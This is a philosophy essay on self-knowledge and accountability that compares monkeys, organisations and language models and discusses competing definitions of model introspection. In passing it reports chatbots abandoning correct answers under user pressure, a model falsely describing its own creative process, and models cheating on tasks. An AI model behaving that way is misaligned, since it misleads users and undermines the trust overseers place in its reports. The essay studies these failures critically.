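Some animals may know something about their own minds. In *Rhesus Monkeys Know When They Remember* (2001), Robert Hampton showed two monkeys a picture and, after a delay, often let them choose whether to take a memory test. They got a peanut for picking out the right picture, or a guaranteed but less appealing pellet for declining the test. The monkeys did better on tests they had chosen to take than on tests they couldn't decline, and they declined far more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. They had to choose before seeing the test, so they couldn't have been judging how hard it looked.

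The ability to pass a test is a disposition, so these monkeys seem to have known whether they had a certain disposition. Carruthers disagrees. In *Meta-Cognition in Animals* (2008), he argues that beliefs and desires about the world, held more or less strongly, can explain the animals' choices in such experiments. Perhaps a monkey expects a peanut from the test only if it remembers the picture. It would not have to think about its own memory, just as a thirsty man can reach for a glass without thinking about his thirst.

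Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, quote a definition by Kammerer and Frankish that is deliberately broad enough to include animals and AI. Under this definition, a process is introspection if a system uses it to represent its own current mental states and can use that information to control its behaviour. Hampton's monkeys clearly used their memories to control their behaviour, but Carruthers disputes whether they represented those memories or merely had them, so even this broad definition doesn't settle whether they introspect. Singh and colleagues asked much the same question about language models, namely whether a network represents a state as its own.

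If Hampton is right, the monkeys have self-knowledge without being accountable, because nobody could reasonably resent a monkey for taking a test it was going to fail.

### Organisations

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that organisations can be agents, because they can represent the world, have goals and act on both. One might suppose that what an organisation believes is just what most of its members believe. List and Pettit use a voting puzzle to show why this doesn't work. Suppose three trustees of a village hall vote on three questions:

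| | Is the roof unsafe? | If it is unsafe, must the hall close? | Must the hall close? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beth | Yes | No | No |
| Carlos | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each trustee is consistent, the majority's answers are inconsistent. The trustees can fix this only if they notice what they have already decided and revise one of the answers. They might keep the first two answers and close the hall, although two of the three trustees think it should stay open. So an organisation needs to keep track of its own judgements to be rational. Burge said much the same of people like Carol, who had to notice that her beliefs about the ferry conflicted.

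The trustees can't find out what the trust believes by introspection, since each would find only their own opinion. They read the minutes instead. A neighbour with a copy could do the same, so the trust's only privileged access to its beliefs comes from keeping its records private.

But an organisation does have an unusual kind of authority over its official position. Baldwin compared avowals to promises, but a person can say he believes in God without believing it. This problem hardly arises for a board's official position. If a trust's board resolves that the roof is unsafe, that is the trust's position, even if one member voted for the resolution only to get home sooner. Baldwin's comparison may therefore suit organisations better than people.

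However, an official position isn't enough for a commitment in Bilgrami's sense, which requires a readiness to do better after falling short. A company may announce that it is committed to paying its suppliers on time but show no such readiness, paying them late every month and ignoring their complaints.

According to List and Pettit, an organisation can be responsible for what it does if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and controls which option it takes. Some philosophers object that organisations have no feelings, and that blaming a company really means blaming the people who run it. List and Pettit think that blaming only individuals can leave too little blame. For example, a ferry company's procedures might be so muddled that a ship sinks even though each employee did roughly what anyone could expect of them.

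If organisations are accountable, they are a hard case for the transparency thesis. Suppose a housing association has forty clerks who each handle a few applications a month. Together they turn down applicants with foreign names more often than others, but no clerk sees enough applications to notice. On Bilgrami's view, nobody can justifiably resent the association for this bias until the association knows about it. But most of the rejected applicants would probably say it should have kept figures on its decisions.

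Their complaint seems fairer here than it would be against a person. Colin might need years to understand why he marks some applications down, but an association can count its decisions in an afternoon. Bilgrami could allow them to resent the association for knowingly keeping no figures, but not for the bias itself, as in Colin's case after his training course.

Organisations also depend on the self-knowledge of their members. Winokur (2021) argues in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves* that people's privileged knowledge of their own attitudes makes complex group action possible. If Amir offers to find a roofer and Beth offers to raise the money, each has to know their own intentions so that the other can plan around them. The trust can look up its past decisions in the minutes, but its members would make few worthwhile decisions together if they had to infer their intentions from watching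 themselves.

### Could a rational creature be blind to its own mind?

Sydney Shoemaker thinks that self-knowledge comes with rationality. He argues against the inner sense account, on which people detect their own mental states through a mechanism rather like sight. On that account, a rational person could lack inner sense, just as a rational person can lack sight. Such a person would be "self-blind". They would understand what beliefs are but could learn about their own only in the way other people learn about them.

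Shoemaker argues that there couldn't be such a man. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A rational man who understands the word "believe" can see that it is absurd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is."
2. So he can see that if he is prepared to say that it's raining, he should also say yes when someone asks whether he believes it.
3. He can also see why it is useful to tell people what he believes, for example when they are planning something together.
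4. He would therefore speak and act just like someone with ordinary self-knowledge, and there would be no reason to deny that he had it.

Step 4 is open to question. The man might have learned to treat "Do you believe it's raining?" as a polite way of asking whether it's raining. He would then give the right answers without having any belief about himself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different objection from Amy Kind. Even if Shoemaker is right that rational creatures can know their own minds, this doesn't tell us how they do it. Every hawk that hunts well can see, but it still needs its eyes to find mice. Similarly, perhaps rational creatures need an inner sense to be rational.

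Shoemaker's argument also offers little help with most dispositions because, as with the transparency method, no question about the world can replace the question "Am I irritable?" A man could be perfectly rational about the world and still not know that he snaps at waiters.

A language model resembles the self-blind man in some ways. When asked whether it thinks that Lima is in Peru, it usually gives the answer it would give if asked whether Lima is in Peru. It learned to use "I think" this way from human writing, but that alone can't rule out that it knows what it believes, because children also learn the phrase from other people. If the model were rational and had the concept of belief, Shoemaker's argument would suggest that it knows it has beliefs like the one about Lima. It might still be unable to say how often it gives in when a user objects.

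### Oblomov

Bilgrami describes an inactive man, Oblomov, who lacks any practical point of view. He thinks about everything, including himself, as a detached observer would.

Oblomov could work out that the people of some region eat too few calories each day to stay healthy, but he couldn't see their hunger as a reason to send food. He could think "This is desired by me", but not "This is desirable". He could predict that he would stay in bed, but he could never intend to get up. Since he never tries to live up to anything, he has no commitments for the authority thesis to apply to.

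He might still know his own dispositions very well. If he had watched himself for thirty years, he could predict his own behaviour better than anyone else. He would be like Moran's perfect self-observer, who knows everything that goes on in her mind but does not decide any of it.

Oblomov is somewhat hard to imagine, though. In his reply to Normore, Bilgrami says that even someone who studies the world in a detached way does so as an agent. Likewise, in "I predict that I will stay in bed", the first "I" refers to the person as an agent. If that's right, Oblomov can't really calculate or predict. Someone who does a sum ought to correct it if he finds a mistake, and accepting this would already be a commitment. Bilgrami could say that figures and predictions merely occur to Oblomov, just as desires are supposed to assail him. But then Oblomov would be less like a scientist, because he would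 only receive results and not work them out.

Normore considers the reverse case of someone with a practical point of view but no detached one. He doubts that this person's point of view would be much like ours, because people deciding what to do have to ask what would happen if they did it. The gambler, for example, can't make a sensible plan for Saturday without considering his record. Bilgrami replies that people move between the two points of view but never occupy both at once, because they can't decide what to do while predicting what they will do. On his view, the gambler has to stop predicting what he will do in order to make a resolution.

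Animals seem to be the opposite of Oblomov. A monkey that sees a branch as something to climb is thoroughly engaged with the world, even if it never thinks it ought to climb anything. A practical point of view seems necessary for commitment but not sufficient.

A model trained only to continue texts is easy to compare with Oblomov. When it continues a story in which a character says "I'll hand in the wallet", it hasn't resolved to hand in anything. The comparison is less obvious for a model that works through a long task for a user and checks and corrects its results, because this model acts on its conclusions, which Oblomov never does. One might still say that it is only producing what a helpful assistant would do next.

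### What counts as introspection in a model

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* cites Robert Long's argument that language models are not inherently incapable of introspection and could be trained to do it. Whether they have learned to introspect depends partly on how introspection is defined. Comșa and Shanahan propose what they call a lightweight definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report.

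Comșa and Shanahan apply the definition to two examples. In the first, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini claimed, among other things, to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. They conclude that it was imitating what human writers say about their work. In the second, they asked an older version of Gemini whether its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, was high or low. It correctly inferred that the setting was low from the consistency and focus of its recent responses. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the setting affected the responses, which in turn affected the report.

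Comșa and Shanahan aren't troubled that the model learned about itself from its own text. They point out that on some accounts, such as Ryle's, people learn about themselves in much the same way.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object to the lightweight definition with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He reads it and says, correctly, that he has a fever. His fever caused the reading and the reading caused his report, so the definition seems to count this as introspection, even though anybody in the room could have read the thermometer.

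"Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI" proposes a stricter definition, on which a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. The paper's reason is practical. If a model learns about itself only as an outsider would, people who want to know whether it is safe might as well ask an outsider. In the paper's temperature experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models could. The paper adds that larger or better models may be able to introspect, and cites Binder and colleagues' results as evidence of privileged access after fine-tuning.

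The stricter definition makes introspection depend on what outsiders can do. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gives hunger as an example of something people know about themselves without observing their own behaviour. If someone invented a cheap scanner that detected hunger more reliably than hungry people do, then by an analogous definition for people, nobody would introspect hunger any more, though nothing about being hungry would have changed. Song and colleagues admit that their definition doesn't fit every intuition about extreme cases, since they designed it for practical purposes. It seems the better of the two definitions for deciding whether to trust a model's reports, but what causes a report matters more than who else could have made it when the question is how a system knows its own states.

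Neither definition mentions commitments or blame. Lindsey's experiments, for example, may show that some models have a limited and unreliable awareness of their internal states, but a model could have this awareness without being accountable for anything.

### Could a model have commitments?

Suppose a chatbot says, "I'm committed to giving accurate answers." Its statement might have authority for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot knows. Winokur defends a version of expressivism on which people's statements about their mental states are authoritative because the statements display those states, whether or not the speaker also knows of them. On this view, the chatbot's statement has authority only if the chatbot has the commitment it expresses. By Bilgrami's test, the chatbot has that commitment if it is ready to accept criticism for inaccurate answers and try to do better.

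Chatbots usually apologise for and correct mistakes that users point out, but many also apologise for correct answers when users say they are wrong, like the dog that cowers whether or not it chewed the shoe. Accepting criticism means taking it to be deserved, so a chatbot that gives way to any criticism isn't really accepting it. A better sign of commitment than apologising would be admitting real mistakes, standing by correct answers under pressure, and being more careful afterwards.

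A chatbot that promises to stop using exclamation marks may keep its promise for the rest of the conversation but use them again in the next one. Within the first conversation, it roughly meets McGeer's demand to bring its actions into line with its words. A stored note could preserve the correction in later conversations. But if the chatbot improves only because its developers retrain it, the developers seem to be the ones trying to do better.

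Even a chatbot that passed every such test might not convince Bilgrami. He allows that readiness may involve second-order dispositions, and researchers can test a model for these. If having the right dispositions is enough for commitment, it shouldn't matter whether the system is made of neurons or silicon. But he denies that commitments reduce to dispositions. A sceptic can therefore insist that the chatbot has only the dispositions of someone who thinks they ought to be accurate, and doesn't itself think that it ought to be. It is hard to see what further evidence could answer the sceptic, or why the same doubt wouldn't arise about other people.

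### Could anyone be justified in resenting a model?

People get angry with chatbots, but they also get angry with printers, so anger alone doesn't show that they regard chatbots as agents. When a model misleads its users, its developers normally retrain it, much as Bilgrami's determinist recommends repairing human wrongdoers instead of blaming them. Nobody seems to think that retraining fails to respect the model as an agent.

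A defender of AI accountability could appeal to organisations. List and Pettit's conditions are about choice, understanding and control, and don't require feelings, so if a bank can meet them, perhaps a sufficiently capable model could too. One reply is that the people in a bank can feel ashamed when it is reproached and may then change how it behaves, whereas a model contains no such people. But anyone who replies this way must accept that reproach is appropriate partly because of the feelings of those who receive it, which List and Pettit's conditions leave out.

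Bilgrami's view that reactive attitudes are justified by the things they serve, such as friendship, does not by itself justify having them towards a chatbot. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening may feel grateful to it, and let down when it forgets his birthday. The value of friendship gives him a reason to have these attitudes towards his friends, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is one of them.

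If some future model did qualify, then according to the transparency thesis it would know every disposition for which anyone could justifiably resent it. If it knew as little about its tendencies as the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested, it would be accountable for very few of them. Its developers, however, might have measured how often it gave in to users or cheated on tasks, and released it anyway. They would then know about a disposition that the model didn't know it had, and users could resent them for releasing the model, much as a neighbour might resent a dog owner who knew the dog would bite.
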